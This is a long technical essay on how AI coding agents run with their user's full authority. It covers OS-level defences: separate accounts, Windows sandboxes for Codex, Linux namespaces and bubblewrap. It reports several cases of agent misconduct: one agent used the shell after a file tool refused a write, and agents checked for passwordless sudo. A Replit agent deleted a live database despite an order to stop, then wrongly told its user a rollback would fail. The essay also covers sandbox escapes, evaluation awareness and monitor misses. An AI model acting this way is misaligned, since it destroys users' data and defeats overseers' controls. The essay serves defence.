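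Better resistance to injected text may not help in such a case. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model matched or outperformed Opus 5 on every prompt-injection test, yet refused malicious requests less often than any other model compared. Those tests left out the additional safeguards the company applies in its products.

Experienced users of Claude Code let it act without approval about twice as often as new users do, but they also interrupt it mid-task more often. They may be overseeing it better, by watching the direction of the work instead of each step. This probably works for slow mistakes, such as an agent rewriting the wrong part of a program, because the user can stop it and restore the earlier version. It does little against the theft of a key, which can take less than a second and cannot be reversed by interrupting the agent.

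Anthropic itself has doubts about this kind of supervision, because it takes skill and attention, agents are writing more ambitious commands, and one person will struggle to follow several agents at once. Attempts to stop an agent's work can also fail. In all five runs of a test by Li and colleagues, Claude Code's tool for ending a background task reported success while the process kept running.

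Another option is to have a second model give the approvals, as Claude Code's auto mode does. It blocks only about 0.4 percent of harmless commands, but it misses about 17 percent of what Anthropic calls overeager actions. When Li and colleagues cut the connections of two such monitors or replaced their replies with empty or garbled ones, both monitors blocked the action every time. However, each monitor's input includes the text of the action it is judging, and the agent wrote that text. Anthropic treats auto mode as one layer of defence to use inside a sandbox. Its sandbox for Claude Code cut permission requests by 84 percent, because the agent no longer has to ask about most of what it does there.

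### Protections that operating systems have and agents lack

The title *Ring-0 by Default* refers to the processor's most privileged state, which Saltzer and Schroeder describe as marked by a single bit. An agent runs as an ordinary process, not in that state, and the kernel still keeps it out of Bob's files. The comparison is about what happens inside the agent, where Alice's request, a tool's result and a downloaded extension can all lead to actions with Alice's full authority.

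To see which internal protections agents have, Li and colleagues used a checklist of 116 mechanisms from standard operating systems textbooks, in 19 groups such as processes, files, networking and the clock. They looked for a counterpart to each mechanism in agents' documentation and source code and in research from 2022 to 2026. They counted a protection as enforced only if it met three criteria that James Anderson set out in 1972: no action can avoid it, the program it governs cannot alter it, and it is simple enough to verify. A rule in the system prompt meets none of these criteria.

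| Verdict | Mechanisms | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isomorphic | 11 | works essentially as in an operating system | reading files |
| Degraded | 26 | exists, but depends on the model's obedience or on a check that another route avoids | a limit on file paths that the shell ignores |
| Missing | 65 | no counterpart found | a memory limit for each task |
| Mutated | 14 | exists but works differently, so the usual reasoning fails | the model chooses what runs next |

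A further label, "novel", overlaps with the others and marks nine problems that operating systems never had. In one, an attacker makes an agent use up its tokens, the units in which companies bill for a model's work, so the victim loses money as well as computing time. Of the 11 isomorphic mechanisms, seven are functions and only four are protections. Those four, which include sandboxing, all work at the boundary between the agent and the computer.

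Li and colleagues then ran thirteen experiments on Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, covering 25 of the mechanisms. All three agents used the same model, gpt-6.1-sol, and each run began in a fresh container, an isolated environment, with no route to the internet. In some runs, a script issued the tool calls in place of the model, which shows what the harness blocks regardless of the model's behavior. In others, the real model chose the tool calls, and they repeated each of those tests five times. They judged the results by the files and processes left in the container, not by the agent's report.

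Sixteen mechanisms behaved as the earlier analysis had predicted, seven needed a more precise description, and two were reclassified from missing to degraded. In one of the clearest results, Gemini CLI's file tool refused to write outside the workspace (the folder the agent may change), even in its most permissive mode, but a shell command could write to the same place. With the real model, the agent wrote the file through the shell in all five runs, in four of them after the file tool had refused. The harness applied the check to only one tool, whereas a kernel applies it to the process and therefore to every tool the process starts.

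A coding agent can start sub-agents to work on parts of a task, and these also inherit its rights, much as child processes inherit a UID. In all 45 runs, a sub-agent could write outside the workspace if and only if its parent could.

The model's behavior made up for some missing checks. In one test, someone else changed a file while the agent was working on it. Most of the file-writing tools would have let the agent overwrite that change, but the model preserved it in all 99 valid runs, either by rereading the file or by appending to it. Users benefit from this behavior but can't rely on it as they can on a permission bit, because a different model, or the same model given misleading text, may behave differently.

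Li and colleagues list several limits to their findings. They tested three agents with one model and no user present, and the makers may change the products at any time. They chose the 25 mechanisms partly because they could test them safely, so the sample is not random, and 84 of the 116 verdicts are based on analysis alone. An outcome that occurs in all five runs is statistically compatible with a true rate as low as 57 percent. The experiments tested whether a barrier exists and did not measure how often attacks succeed.

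The 65 missing mechanisms also shouldn't be read as 65 holes that an attacker can use. Under the study's rules, a sandbox around an agent doesn't change any verdict about the agent's interior, even if it would prevent the damage. A text editor would do badly on much of the same checklist, since it relies on the operating system for things like quotas and a tamper-proof audit log. The editor's gaps matter less than an agent's, however, because an editor doesn't follow instructions in the files it opens.

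### Damage without an attacker

An agent can overstep its limits even if nobody is attacking it, though newer models may do so less often. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, was less prone to escape sandboxes in controlled tests (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*).

A model can ignore a stranger's instructions and still take a forbidden shortcut to finish its user's task. Prompt-injection tests measure only the first behavior. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5, an earlier model, had the best result any model had yet achieved on a prompt-injection benchmark by Gray Swan, but that result does not show whether the model takes such shortcuts.

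The improvement in Mythos 5.2 may be partly due to its ability to recognize a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that in Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2, awareness of being tested shaped a choice the model made in 43 percent of transcripts, compared with 36 percent for Opus 5.5. Anthropic offers little estimate of how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction, which is a reason not to treat the sandbox result as a forecast of what the model will do on a customer's machine.

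In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an application with an agent from the company Replit. He had told the agent to make no more changes without permission, but it ran commands that wiped the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and almost as many companies. The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback would not work, but he recovered the data.

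The agent ran on Replit's servers, so the UID on Lemkin's own computer was not involved, but the problem was the same as on Alice's laptop. Lemkin's order to stop was text for the model to interpret, and it did not remove the agent's permission to delete everything in the database. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable, and the company began to separate development databases from live ones automatically. An agent that can reach only the development database cannot delete live records, even if it misunderstands what it reads.

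## Running the program as a separate low-privilege user

The kernel already stops Bob's editor from opening Alice's private files. If Alice's coding agent ran under its own UID, with an account that owns almost no files, the kernel would stop it in the same way, without any change to the permission check.

### Service accounts

Administrators have long used separate low-privilege accounts for daemons, the background programs that serve web pages, deliver mail or accept logins. OpenSSH, a free program for logging in to remote machines, includes notes describing a typical service account, sshd. The administrator must lock the account and give it no working shell, so that nobody can log in to it. Other daemons must not use it, because two daemons with the same UID are as exposed to each other as Alice's programs are.

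The AWS documentation page *Run jobs as dedicated OS users* advises giving each queue of computing jobs its own account, with only the rights its jobs need, so that a job can't access another queue's files or processes.

Running as a separate low-privilege user works well for a daemon whose needs are small and fixed. It is harder for a daemon that needs root for part of its work, such as the SSH server, which has to check passwords and start a session for whoever logs in.

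### Privilege separation in OpenSSH

The SSH server once kept root's rights for the whole of every connection, so an exploitable bug anywhere in it could give an attacker the machine. Provos, Friedl and Honeyman (2003), in *Preventing Privilege Escalation*, divided the work between two processes with different UIDs:

1. For each connection, the server starts a monitor, which keeps root's rights. The monitor forks a child.
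2. The child makes an empty directory the root of its file system, so it has no files to open, and switches to an otherwise unused UID. It then handles all the data from the network.
3. When the child needs something that takes privilege, it sends the monitor a request. The monitor accepts only the few kinds of request that make sense at that stage of the login, and shuts down if it receives any other.
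4. The monitor returns a result and keeps the secret. For example, it signs a message with the server's private key but never gives the child the key.
5. After a successful login, the child passes its state to the monitor and exits. The monitor forks a new process, which takes the UID of the person who logged in. This process still asks the monitor for a terminal, which it receives as an open file descriptor.

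The change altered about 950 of OpenSSH's 44,000 lines and added about 3,000. Afterwards, two thirds of the code, including libraries, ran without privilege. Provos and colleagues therefore estimated that two thirds of future bugs would give an attacker no extra rights, which assumes bugs are spread evenly through the code.

The record of actual bugs is better evidence. One bug was an overflow in a function that processed network packets. Another was in zlib, a compression library that a review of OpenSSH's own code would not have covered. Either could have given root access to an attacker who had not logged in. In the divided server, both pieces of code run in the low-privilege child process. The division also limited the damage from two flaws that were discovered only after Provos and colleagues had built it. With the division, an uncompressed login took 0.774 seconds instead of 0.767,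 a difference within measurement error. OpenSSH has since made the division mandatory.

An attacker who controls the child can still open connections to other machines on the local network, and the analysis assumes that the kernel has no exploitable flaw. Step 5 leaves a bigger gap for Alice. The process that serves her after login has all of her rights, so privilege separation, which protects root from bugs in the server, does not protect her from the programs she starts in her session.

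### One UID per app on Android

A phone usually has one owner and dozens of apps by strangers, so it is more like Alice's laptop than a server is. According to Android's *Application Sandbox*, the system gives each app its own UID and process. A crossword app can't read the banking app's files for the same reason that Bob can't read Alice's. This holds whatever language the app is written in, because the kernel does the checking.

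Separate UIDs were not enough to protect app data on Android, because an app owns its files, and under discretionary access control an owner can open them to everyone. Some apps did, which leaked data and created confused deputies. Android first tightened the default mode of an app's home directory from 751 to 700. The old mode let any other app pass through the directory to a readable file whose name it could guess. But apps could override the new default, so Android 9 put each newer app under its own set of rules in SELinux, a mandatory access control system, that stop it from making its data readable by everyone. Other layers limit the system calls an app can make and the parts of the file system it can see.

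Android apps share files through intermediaries that pass on particular items, such as one photo. Alice's editor, compiler and Git have no such intermediaries, so if one of them is given a separate UID, someone has to manually restore the access it needs.

### An account for an agent

Suppose an administrator creates an account named agent on Alice's Linux machine, with UID 1003 and its own home directory. Alice wants the agent to work on /home/alice/shop, which holds the code for a web shop, and on none of her other files.

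Alice could add herself and the agent to a new group, assign the folder to that group, and set the folder's mode to 2770. The leading 2 is the set-group-ID bit, which on a directory gives new files the directory's group instead of their creator's. However, programs commonly create files that the group can read but not write, so Alice would often be unable to edit what the agent wrote.

An access control list, or ACL, solves this. It adds entries for named users and groups to the nine permission bits. The kernel compares the process's UID with the file's owner, then with the named users, and then checks the groups, so an entry for UID 1003 can give the agent access without giving Bob any. A directory can also have a default ACL, which new files inside it inherit, so that Alice and the agent can both edit them.

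The agent also needs search permission on /home/alice to reach the folder. *asb*, a small open-source tool for running agents in separate accounts, adds an ACL entry that grants only search on each parent directory. The agent can then pass through Alice's home but can't list it. It could still open a file whose name it can guess, such as Alice's ~/.bashrc, if the file's own permission bits let others read it. The tool therefore offers to first remove everyone's rights except Alice's from the whole home directory.

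A bind mount makes the folder available at a second path, such as /home/agent/shop, that doesn't run through Alice's home directory, so her home can stay at mode 0700. The mount can also be read-only. The files' own permissions still apply, so an ACL or a group is usually needed as well to grant access to them.

With the folder shared and Alice's home closed, the agent's position is as follows:

| What | Access for the agent account |
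|---|---|
| Alice's SSH keys, cloud credentials and browser profile | refused |
| Her shell startup files | refused |
| Her SSH agent's socket | refused |
| The memory of her running programs | refused |
| Her environment variables | none, if the launcher clears them |
| The shop folder | read and write, including any passwords stored in it |
| System programs and most system settings | read only |
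| The list of running processes | visible |
| The internet | open |

*agent-as-unix-user*, a Linux tool by touilleMan, automates most of this and prints each command before running it. It installs a small setuid launcher, owned by root, that only Alice and the agent can run. The launcher clears the environment except for the language and terminal settings, so the agent doesn't get a GitHub token set in Alice's terminal unless she passes it on. The launcher also drops Alice's groups and switches to the agent's UID. Because the launcher sits in a directory that the agent owns, a hostile agent could replace it with a program that Alice would run as herself. To prevent this, the tool compares the hash of the launcher's contents with a stored hash before each use.

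The account must also have no sudo rights. *Sandbox Coding Agents with a Separate User Account* (joshtronic, 2026) describes moving Claude Code and other agents to a separate account with mostly read-only access. The developer became comfortable running them without approval requests, but many times saw an agent check whether it could use sudo without a password. This is one person's experience, and it doesn't show what the agent would have done with root. But if sudo requires no password, a separate account with sudo rights would provide no protection.

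### Users or containers

Most developers who want to isolate a program use a container, which gives the program its own set of system files. touilleMan argues that a separate user needs fewer resources and is easier to understand. It doesn't take up gigabytes of disk, nobody has to start or stop it, and Alice can predict its effect from rules she already relies on to keep Bob out.

*sandbox-ai-dev* (2026), a similar project that runs tools under an account named ai-dev, instead argues that a container or virtual machine is awkward to work in because its system installation doesn't match the developer's. The developer therefore gradually moves in tools, settings and credentials until it holds everything an attacker would want to steal. The project also doesn't rely on agents' built-in sandboxes, because they differ from one agent to the next and an agent can usually find a way around them.

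The project also offers a version that uses Linux namespaces, which containers are built on, and acknowledges that this version isolates the program more strongly. It starts with no access and adds permissions, whereas a separate user starts on a shared machine, where the administrator has to remove any access the program shouldn't have. Namespaces are therefore the better design by the principle of fail-safe defaults. The project still recommends the separate user to most people because they can check it without learning how namespaces work. This is reasonable if they do check it, since a file left readable by mistake produces no error message.

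The project lets sandboxed programs open windows on the user's own desktop, which is convenient but makes isolation harder. It has to place a filter between the programs and the desktop to stop them from reading the clipboard or recording the screen. A program can still open a tiny transparent window, take the keyboard focus and read the clipboard the ordinary way, unless the user has set the desktop to prevent focus stealing. An agent that works only in a terminal needs neither the desktop access nor the filter.

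### OpenAI's sandbox for Codex on Windows

Windows also decides access by account. OpenAI first tried to sandbox Codex there without a separate account, then concluded that it needed one, as Wiesen recounts in a May 2026 engineering post, *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*. When he joined the team in September 2025, Windows users had to either approve nearly every command or let Codex do anything. OpenAI wanted commands to be able to read almost any file but write only in the workspace, and to use the internet only with permission.

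Wiesen's team considered three existing Windows features and rejected them all:

- AppContainer confines an app that declares in advance what it needs. Codex runs shells, Git, Python and whatever else a task requires, so it can't declare that.
- Windows Sandbox is a disposable virtual machine. It isolates well, but Codex has to work on the user's own files with the user's own tools, and the Home editions of Windows don't include it.
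- Integrity levels stop a process marked "low" from writing to anything marked higher. OpenAI would have had to mark the workspace as low, and then every low-integrity process on the machine could have written there.

The team's first design, the "unelevated" sandbox, didn't require an administrator. It kept the user's identity and added another. Windows identifies each user and group by a security identifier, or SID, and its ACLs list SIDs. A program can also create a SID that belongs to no user. Codex created one named sandbox-write and gave it write access to the workspace, except for a few sensitive folders. It then started each command with a write-restricted token, a record of the process's identity that makes Windows allow a write only if both the user and at least one SID on a short list have permission. The list includes sandbox-write. If Codex runs Python for Alice, Python can change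 files in the workspace but not her tax returns, because no SID on the list has permission to write to them. The ordinary Unix check has no equivalent of this list.

Restricting network access was harder because Codex could not add firewall rules without administrator rights. Instead, it set environment variables that sent web traffic to a dead address, and it put fake versions of the SSH programs where a command would find them first. This blocked ordinary tools, but a program that ignored the variables and opened its own connection could still reach the network. Wiesen judged this too risky.

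The design would have failed even with an administrator's help, because no Windows firewall rule could match only Codex and the programs it starts. The firewall can't match a made-up SID such as sandbox-write. A rule for Alice's account would also block her browser. A rule for codex.exe would miss the programs that Codex starts, and a rule for python.exe would block Alice's own use of Python.

The current "elevated" sandbox therefore runs commands under one of two new accounts, CodexSandboxOffline or CodexSandboxOnline. A firewall rule blocks all outgoing traffic from CodexSandboxOffline but doesn't apply to CodexSandboxOnline. The sandbox still uses the write-restricted token. Codex itself still runs as Alice, so it no longer shares an account with the commands it allows or blocks.

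The redesign requires an administrator to approve the setup, which creates the accounts, stores their passwords and adds the firewall rules. According to OpenAI's *Windows*, a page of the Codex documentation, some company laptops block one or more of these steps. On others the setup succeeds, but company policy denies the new accounts the kind of login they need, so every command fails. Codex can fall back on the unelevated sandbox, which has weaker network control.

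The new accounts also can't read Alice's files by default, because Windows prevents one user from reading another's profile folder. The setup therefore grants them read access to her profile folder and the main system folders. This is slow, so it runs in the background, and the list of folders is a best guess, so Codex has a command for adding another. Granting this access removes much of the privacy that a separate account would have provided. The sandbox limits what commands can change and where they can send data, but a command can still read many of Alice's private files and, if she allows it internet access, send them elsewhere.

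Finally, Codex needed another program to launch the commands because, when running as Alice, it could create a restricted token for a sandbox account but could not reliably start a process with that token. It now starts a small runner under the sandbox account, and the runner restricts its own token and starts the command. On Linux, the launcher in agent-as-unix-user does a similar job more simply, because a process that starts with root privileges can change its UID.

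### What a separate account leaves open

A separate account protects only the files whose permissions keep that account out. On Linux, many files are readable by all users, so the agent can still read them. The asb command that closes a home directory to other users doesn't record the old permissions, and it can break a web server or backup program that reads files there. Windows has similar gaps. OpenAI warns that its Windows sandbox can't fully protect a folder that everyone can write to.

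A separate UID doesn't restrict network access by itself, but it makes it possible to write a rule that does, as the second Codex design showed. On Linux, agent-as-unix-user includes an example that sends the agent account's web traffic through a filter, allows address lookups and drops everything else, without affecting Alice's browser. Alice can also limit the account's memory and processor time so that a runaway test can't freeze her machine.

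All the accounts still share one kernel, and a program that exploits a flaw in it can become root. sandbox-ai-dev rates the probability of a successful attack as negligible, while asb advises running hostile code in a virtual machine. asb's advice looks safer in late 2026, because AI models are getting better at finding such flaws. ThreatRoundup's *Microsoft Wants to Police the AI Agents on Your Windows PCs* (2026) reports that Microsoft fixed more than 1,000 vulnerabilities in its November update, compared with fewer than 100 in March. Those figures cover all kinds of Microsoft software and don't measure flaws in Linux, but they make it hard to dismiss the risk of an unknown kernel flaw.

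Day-to-day work also becomes more awkward. The agent owns the files it creates, so Alice can't change their permission bits even when an ACL lets her edit them. Many backup and synchronization programs silently drop ACLs, so the agent may lose access to files after a restore. Tools that Alice installed in her home directory have to be installed again for the agent. She could share her copies, but if the agent could write to them, it could alter one and wait for her to run it.

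The original problem remains within the new account, because every program the agent starts runs as UID 1003, including the setup scripts of any packages it installs, and can reach every project that Alice has shared with that account. Each project that should stay separate needs its own account, and an administrator must create each one. VOLTTRON's *Running Agents as Unix Users* describes a platform that handles this with limited sudo rights to add and delete users, creating a Unix user for every software agent installed on it. Ordinary users can get extra UIDs without an administrator only through a different mechanism, Linux user namespaces.

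The kernel also has no record that UID 1003 acts for Alice. If she leaves the accounts department and loses access to its files, an ACL entry that names the agent stays in force until somebody removes it. If Bob uses the same agent account, his tasks can access whatever Alice has shared with that account. katosh, who maintains an agent sandbox, proposes giving each person on a multi-user machine a separate AI account, such as alice_ai. This keeps Bob's agent away from Alice's projects and makes the logs readable, but an administrator still has to keep each pair of accounts in sync.

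Microsoft is trying to build the link into Windows. Its *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025) describes a preview in which each agent has its own account and can request access to six of the user's folders, such as Documents and Downloads. One of its principles is that an agent must never have more rights than the user who started it. Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) adds sessions that run under distinct accounts and attribute everything an agent does to the agent's own identity. Millward's *Microsoft's AI-Powered Windows Strategy* (2026) reported that Microsoft made the underlying containment system generally available in October 2026. According to the announcement *Microsoft Execution Containers*, support for distinguishing an agent's activity from its user's through Entra, Microsoft's identity service, was still to come.

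## Linux sandboxing by limiting what a program can see

When a program runs under a separate account, the kernel refuses its requests for Alice's files. Linux can also hide those files from the program, so that a path such as ~/.ssh doesn't exist for it. The program can keep running as UID 1000, and on most distributions Alice can set this up without an administrator.

### Namespaces

According to the Linux manual page *namespaces(7)*, a namespace wraps a shared system resource so that the processes inside it appear to have their own copy. Linux has eight types of namespace. A process's children normally stay in their parent's namespaces, so if the crossword game downloads a script and runs it, the script sees no more than the game does.

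Mount namespaces control which files a process sees. Linux builds its directory tree from mounts, each of which attaches a disk or folder at some path. Normally the game sees the same tree as every other program, including Alice's keys in /home/alice/.ssh. A new mount namespace starts with a copy of the existing mounts. The program that launches the game can then mount an empty folder over /home/alice in that namespace alone. The home directory then appears empty to the game, but Alice's editor can still open her files.

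The game can normally list every process on the machine and stop any that run under Alice's UID. In a new process namespace (called a PID namespace in Linux), the game sees only the processes in that namespace, numbered from 1. Firefox has no number there, so the game can't stop it or look for its memory under /proc, the folder in which the kernel lists processes. The launcher also has to mount a fresh /proc, because the old one would still list every process on the machine.

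In the ordinary network namespace, the game can use Alice's Wi-Fi and connect to services on her machine, such as a test database. In a new namespace, it has only a loopback device, a virtual connection that leads back into the same namespace, so it cannot reach the internet or the database.

User namespaces translate user IDs. Each line of the uid_map file has three numbers: the first UID inside the namespace, the first UID outside it and the number of UIDs to translate. The line "0 1000 1" makes Alice's UID, 1000, appear as 0 inside the namespace, so her process runs as root there. The process has every capability, but only over resources that belong to its namespace. It can mount an empty folder there, but it can't load code into the kernel, set the clock or mount a disk. When it opens a file, the kernel translates its UID back to 1000 and makes the usual permission check, so it still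 can't open Bob's private files (Linux man-pages, *user_namespaces(7)*).

Creating any namespace other than a user namespace requires a capability that ordinary users don't normally have. Since Linux 3.8, any user has been able to create a user namespace, gain that capability inside it and then create the other types.

A hostile game could also create its own user namespace, become root there and try to unmount the empty folder that covers Alice's home. The kernel prevents this by locking the mounts that a namespace inherits from a more privileged one. In an example from the *mount_namespaces(7)* man page, root covers the file of password hashes with an empty device. When a process in a new user namespace tries to remove the cover, the kernel returns an error. The kernel locks read-only mounts in the same way, so the process can't make them writable.

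The other four types separate the machine's name, certain channels between processes, some clocks and the view of resource groups.

### Chroot and containers

An older Unix system call, chroot, hides files by changing the directory where a process's absolute paths begin. If the game's root is /srv/game, the path /etc/passwd leads to /srv/game/etc/passwd. The low-privilege child process in OpenSSH uses chroot to confine itself to an empty directory.

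Chroot changes nothing else, so the game would still see every process and have full use of the network. Only a process with the right capability can call chroot, and one that keeps root's rights afterwards can escape. For example, it can call chroot a second time while its current directory is outside the new root, then move up the directory tree. OpenSSH avoids this because its child process gives up root's rights.

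bubblewrap's README, written for a Linux sandboxing tool, describes setuid programs as the traditional way out of a chroot. Bubblewrap makes the kernel ignore the setuid bit for everything it starts, so sudo does not work inside its sandboxes.

A container combines namespaces with its own set of system files and usually with control groups, or cgroups. A cgroup is a set of processes whose combined use of memory, processor time and other resources the kernel can limit. Namespaces don't limit resource use, so a faulty test could fill the laptop's memory even from inside all eight types of namespace. If Alice puts her agent in a cgroup with a four-gigabyte memory limit and its tests need more, the kernel kills a process in that group and her browser keeps running. The cgroup namespace only hides how the machine arranges its groups and doesn't set limits.

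Bubblewrap's README warns against giving ordinary users access to container tools such as Docker, because they can easily turn that access into a root shell on the host. For example, someone who controls a standard Docker installation can start a container that runs as root and has the host's whole disk mounted inside it. Newer "rootless" containers rely on user namespaces to avoid this.

### A sandbox in one command

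Bubblewrap, whose command is bwrap, builds sandboxes from namespaces without needing root. Suppose Alice wants to try some unfamiliar code in /home/alice/shop. She could start a shell for it like this:

```
bwrap \
  --ro-bind / / \
  --dev /dev \
  --proc /proc \
  --tmpfs /run \
  --tmpfs /tmp \
  --tmpfs /home/alice \
  --bind /home/alice/shop /home/alice/shop \
  --chdir /home/alice/shop \
  --unshare-all \
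  --new-session \
  bash
```

Bubblewrap starts with an empty directory tree and fills it as the options direct. The manual page Arch Linux's *bwrap* describes each of them:

| Option | Effect |
|---|---|
| --ro-bind / / | shows the whole system at its usual paths, read-only |
| --dev /dev | replaces the machine's device files with a new, minimal set |
| --proc /proc | mounts a process list for the new namespace |
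| --tmpfs | covers a folder with an empty one held in memory; used here for /run, /tmp and Alice's home |
| --bind | puts the real shop folder back, with permission to write |
| --chdir | starts the shell in that folder |
| --unshare-all | creates new user, process, network and other namespaces |
| --new-session | disconnects the sandbox from Alice's terminal |

Bubblewrap applies the file options in the order given. If --bind came before the --tmpfs for Alice's home, the empty folder would cover the project too.

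Without the last option in the table, a program in the sandbox could insert keystrokes into the terminal, and Alice's ordinary shell would run them after the sandbox exited.

The command covers /run and /tmp because they often contain local sockets, including the SSH agent's. A new network namespace doesn't block access to these sockets, because programs find them by path. A read-only mount doesn't prevent connections either. Bubblewrap's README gives the example of D-Bus, which desktop programs use to send each other requests. A sandboxed program that can reach the D-Bus socket can use it to run commands outside the sandbox.

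If a program in this sandbox tries to read ~/.ssh/id_ed25519, a typical name for a private SSH key, the kernel returns "No such file or directory". Under a separate account, the answer was "Permission denied", which at least suggests that there is something to find. Other attempts fail differently:

- Creating a file in /var/tmp, where Alice can normally write, gives "Read-only file system".
- Adding a line to ~/.bashrc appears to work, but the line goes into a temporary file that disappears when the sandbox closes. Alice's real startup file doesn't change.
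- Fetching a web page fails, usually because the program can't look up the site's address.
- Editing a file in the shop folder works, and the change is permanent.

The sandboxed shell still has Alice's rights to any file it can see. If she keeps a copy of her key on a second disk under /mnt, the program can read it, because the first option exposes the whole system. The program also inherits her environment variables, including any GitHub token, unless she adds --clearenv. Bubblewrap's developers stress that the level of protection depends entirely on the arguments passed to it, and that it isn't a ready-made sandbox.

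In all versions of bubblewrap before 0.12.0, an attacker could make the tool create files outside the sandbox, but only during setup, before any sandboxed program had started (McVittie, 2026, *bubblewrap 0.12.0 fixes writes outside sandbox*). If bubblewrap had to create a file inside a folder that the attacker controlled, such as the contents of a malicious app, the attacker could plant a symbolic link there (a file that redirects to another path). Bubblewrap would follow the link and create the file on the real system, normally with the rights of the user who launched it. Alice's command creates its one missing folder inside an empty directory, so an attacker has nowhere to plant a link, but she should still install the August 2026 release that fixes the flaw.

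### Claude Code's sandbox

On Linux, Claude Code uses bubblewrap to confine the shell commands the model chooses. The sandbox is off by default, and a user turns it on with `/sandbox`. It covers each shell command and every process the command starts.

The October 2026 version of Anthropic's documentation describes default rules that differ from those in Alice's command. A sandboxed command can write only to the working folder, a temporary folder and any others the user has added. Even in the working folder, it can't change certain files that other programs load as settings or code, such as .bashrc, the .vscode folder and Claude Code's own settings. A command that could write to these files might get its own code to run later, outside the sandbox. ChainDrop planted settings files of this kind.

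Reading is much less restricted. By default, a sandboxed command can read almost the whole computer, including credential files, according to Anthropic. The attempt to print Alice's SSH key, which failed under bwrap, would therefore succeed here. Claude Code has no built-in list of credentials to hide, so Alice has to name the files and environment variables herself or block her entire home directory. An example in an older version of Anthropic's *Sandboxing* page blocks reading "~/" with one entry and allows the project folder again with another.

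The default is convenient because compilers and other tools often keep their files in the home directory, but it relies on the network rules to stop a stolen key from leaving the machine. A sandboxed command runs in its own network namespace and can reach the network only through a proxy that checks each destination. When a command needs a new site, Claude Code usually prompts the user, although some modes allow the connection or let another model decide.

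Some tools don't work inside the sandbox at all, including Docker and the file-watching program watchman. When a command fails there, Claude can ask to run it again without the sandbox. What happens next depends on the permission mode:

| Mode | Treatment of the retry |
|---|---|
| Manual, or automatic acceptance of edits | asks the user |
| Auto | a second model judges the command |
| Don't ask | refuses |
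| Bypass permissions | runs without asking |

An earlier rule can also approve the retry. If Alice has allowed every command that begins with "curl", a curl command that fails in the sandbox can run outside it without a prompt. She can turn off such retries with the allowUnsandboxedCommands setting, and she can list commands that should always run outside the sandbox. Anthropic warns that such a list can undo the protection. If it includes a script in the working folder, Claude can rewrite the script and run it with Alice's full rights.

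The sandbox may also fail to start because bubblewrap is missing. By default, Claude Code then runs commands without the sandbox. A company that depends on the sandbox can make Claude Code exit instead, which is much safer when nobody is watching the agent.

Several parts of Claude Code always run outside this sandbox. Its tools for reading and editing files follow the harness's permission rules, so hiding a file from shell commands doesn't hide it from the file-reading tool. Helper programs, including connectors that run on Alice's machine and commands that her settings trigger automatically, have her full access. To enclose all of them, she would have to run Claude Code itself inside a container, a virtual machine or a separate sandbox.

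In its May 2026 engineering post, Anthropic acknowledges the weakness of letting a process outside the sandbox decide when to use it. Injected text or a tired user's approval can lead that process to run a command outside the sandbox.

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports the 84 percent reduction in permission prompts from use inside the company, so other users may see a different reduction. The figure doesn't measure security, since a sandbox that blocked nothing could also remove every prompt. Fewer prompts might make users read the remaining ones more carefully, but the figure doesn't show whether they did, or how many attacks the sandbox stopped.

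### The dispute over unprivileged user namespaces

Alice can use bubblewrap without root because Linux lets ordinary, or unprivileged, users create user namespaces. This also gives them access to kernel code that only root could previously use, such as the code for mounting file systems and setting firewall rules. A bug in that code used to be of little use to attackers because they needed root to reach it. Now an ordinary program can become root in its own namespace, trigger the bug and perhaps gain control of the whole machine. Bubblewrap's README cites CVE-2016-3135, a 2016 case in which user namespaces let ordinary users gain root this way.

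*Restricted unprivileged user namespaces are coming to Ubuntu 23.10* (Loutfi, 2023) describes Ubuntu's compromise. Some distributions already had a switch that turned these namespaces off for the whole system, but it also disabled the programs that used them for protection. Ubuntu instead uses AppArmor, a kernel feature that applies an administrator's rules to individual programs, to control which programs may use them. Ubuntu cites a Google report in which 44 percent of the exploits Google saw needed unprivileged user namespaces. That is substantial, but it is a share of exploits rather than break-ins.

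The compromise broke many programs that use these namespaces in their normal operation, according to *Unprivileged user namespace restrictions break various applications*, a report in Ubuntu's bug tracker, Launchpad. Developers searched the Ubuntu archive for such programs so they could write exemptions.

Ubuntu's developers planned no exemption for bwrap when they restricted unprivileged user namespaces by default in Ubuntu 24.04. According to Launchpad's *Enable unprivileged user namespace restrictions by default*, bwrap can start any program in a new user namespace. If bwrap were exempt, a hostile program could call it to get around the restriction.

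Claude Code's users therefore have to choose between using its sandbox and keeping Ubuntu's restriction fully in force. As of October 2026, Anthropic's instructions in the documentation for Ubuntu 24.04 and later are still to check for the restriction and, if it is active, add an AppArmor profile that lets bwrap create user namespaces. Anthropic points out that the profile applies only to bwrap and not to the commands inside the sandbox. But any program that Alice runs, including the crossword game, can start bwrap and so create user namespaces through it, which Ubuntu's developers wanted to prevent.

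Other users may remove the restriction altogether. In January 2026, a person whose containers had stopped working asked for help on the AppArmor mailing list, in the thread *Need assistance with DENIED userns_create for non-root podman inside an Incus container*. Someone replied that the person could either write a profile for the container or disable the restriction for the whole machine with one command.

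Before user namespaces were widely available, an administrator could install bubblewrap as a setuid program owned by root. This let users create a limited sandbox without giving them full access to user namespaces. But a bug in a setuid program can give an attacker root access. In April, McVittie (2026) reported in *bubblewrap CVE-2026-41163* that a user could attach to bubblewrap with ptrace during sandbox setup, take control of part of the process and gain extra privileges. The flaw affected versions 0.11.0 and 0.11.1 when installed setuid.

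The August release removed the setuid option. McVittie explained that essentially all modern Linux distributions now support unprivileged user namespaces, so the risks of the setuid version were no longer worth taking. Without setuid, bubblewrap has no power that its user lacks. According to its security policy, a malicious user could write an equivalent tool.

On a server with many accounts, Ubuntu's restriction makes sense, because a kernel bug could expose everyone's files to one user. On Alice's laptop, a hostile program can already reach most of the files she values without root. She probably gains more from a sandbox that hides those files than she loses by letting bwrap create namespaces, provided she runs untrusted programs inside it.

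She can also reduce the risk from those programs by adding `--unshare-user` and `--disable-userns` to her command. Bubblewrap then creates the namespaces it needs and prevents the programs inside from creating more user namespaces. The programs can still make ordinary system calls, any of which might contain a bug.

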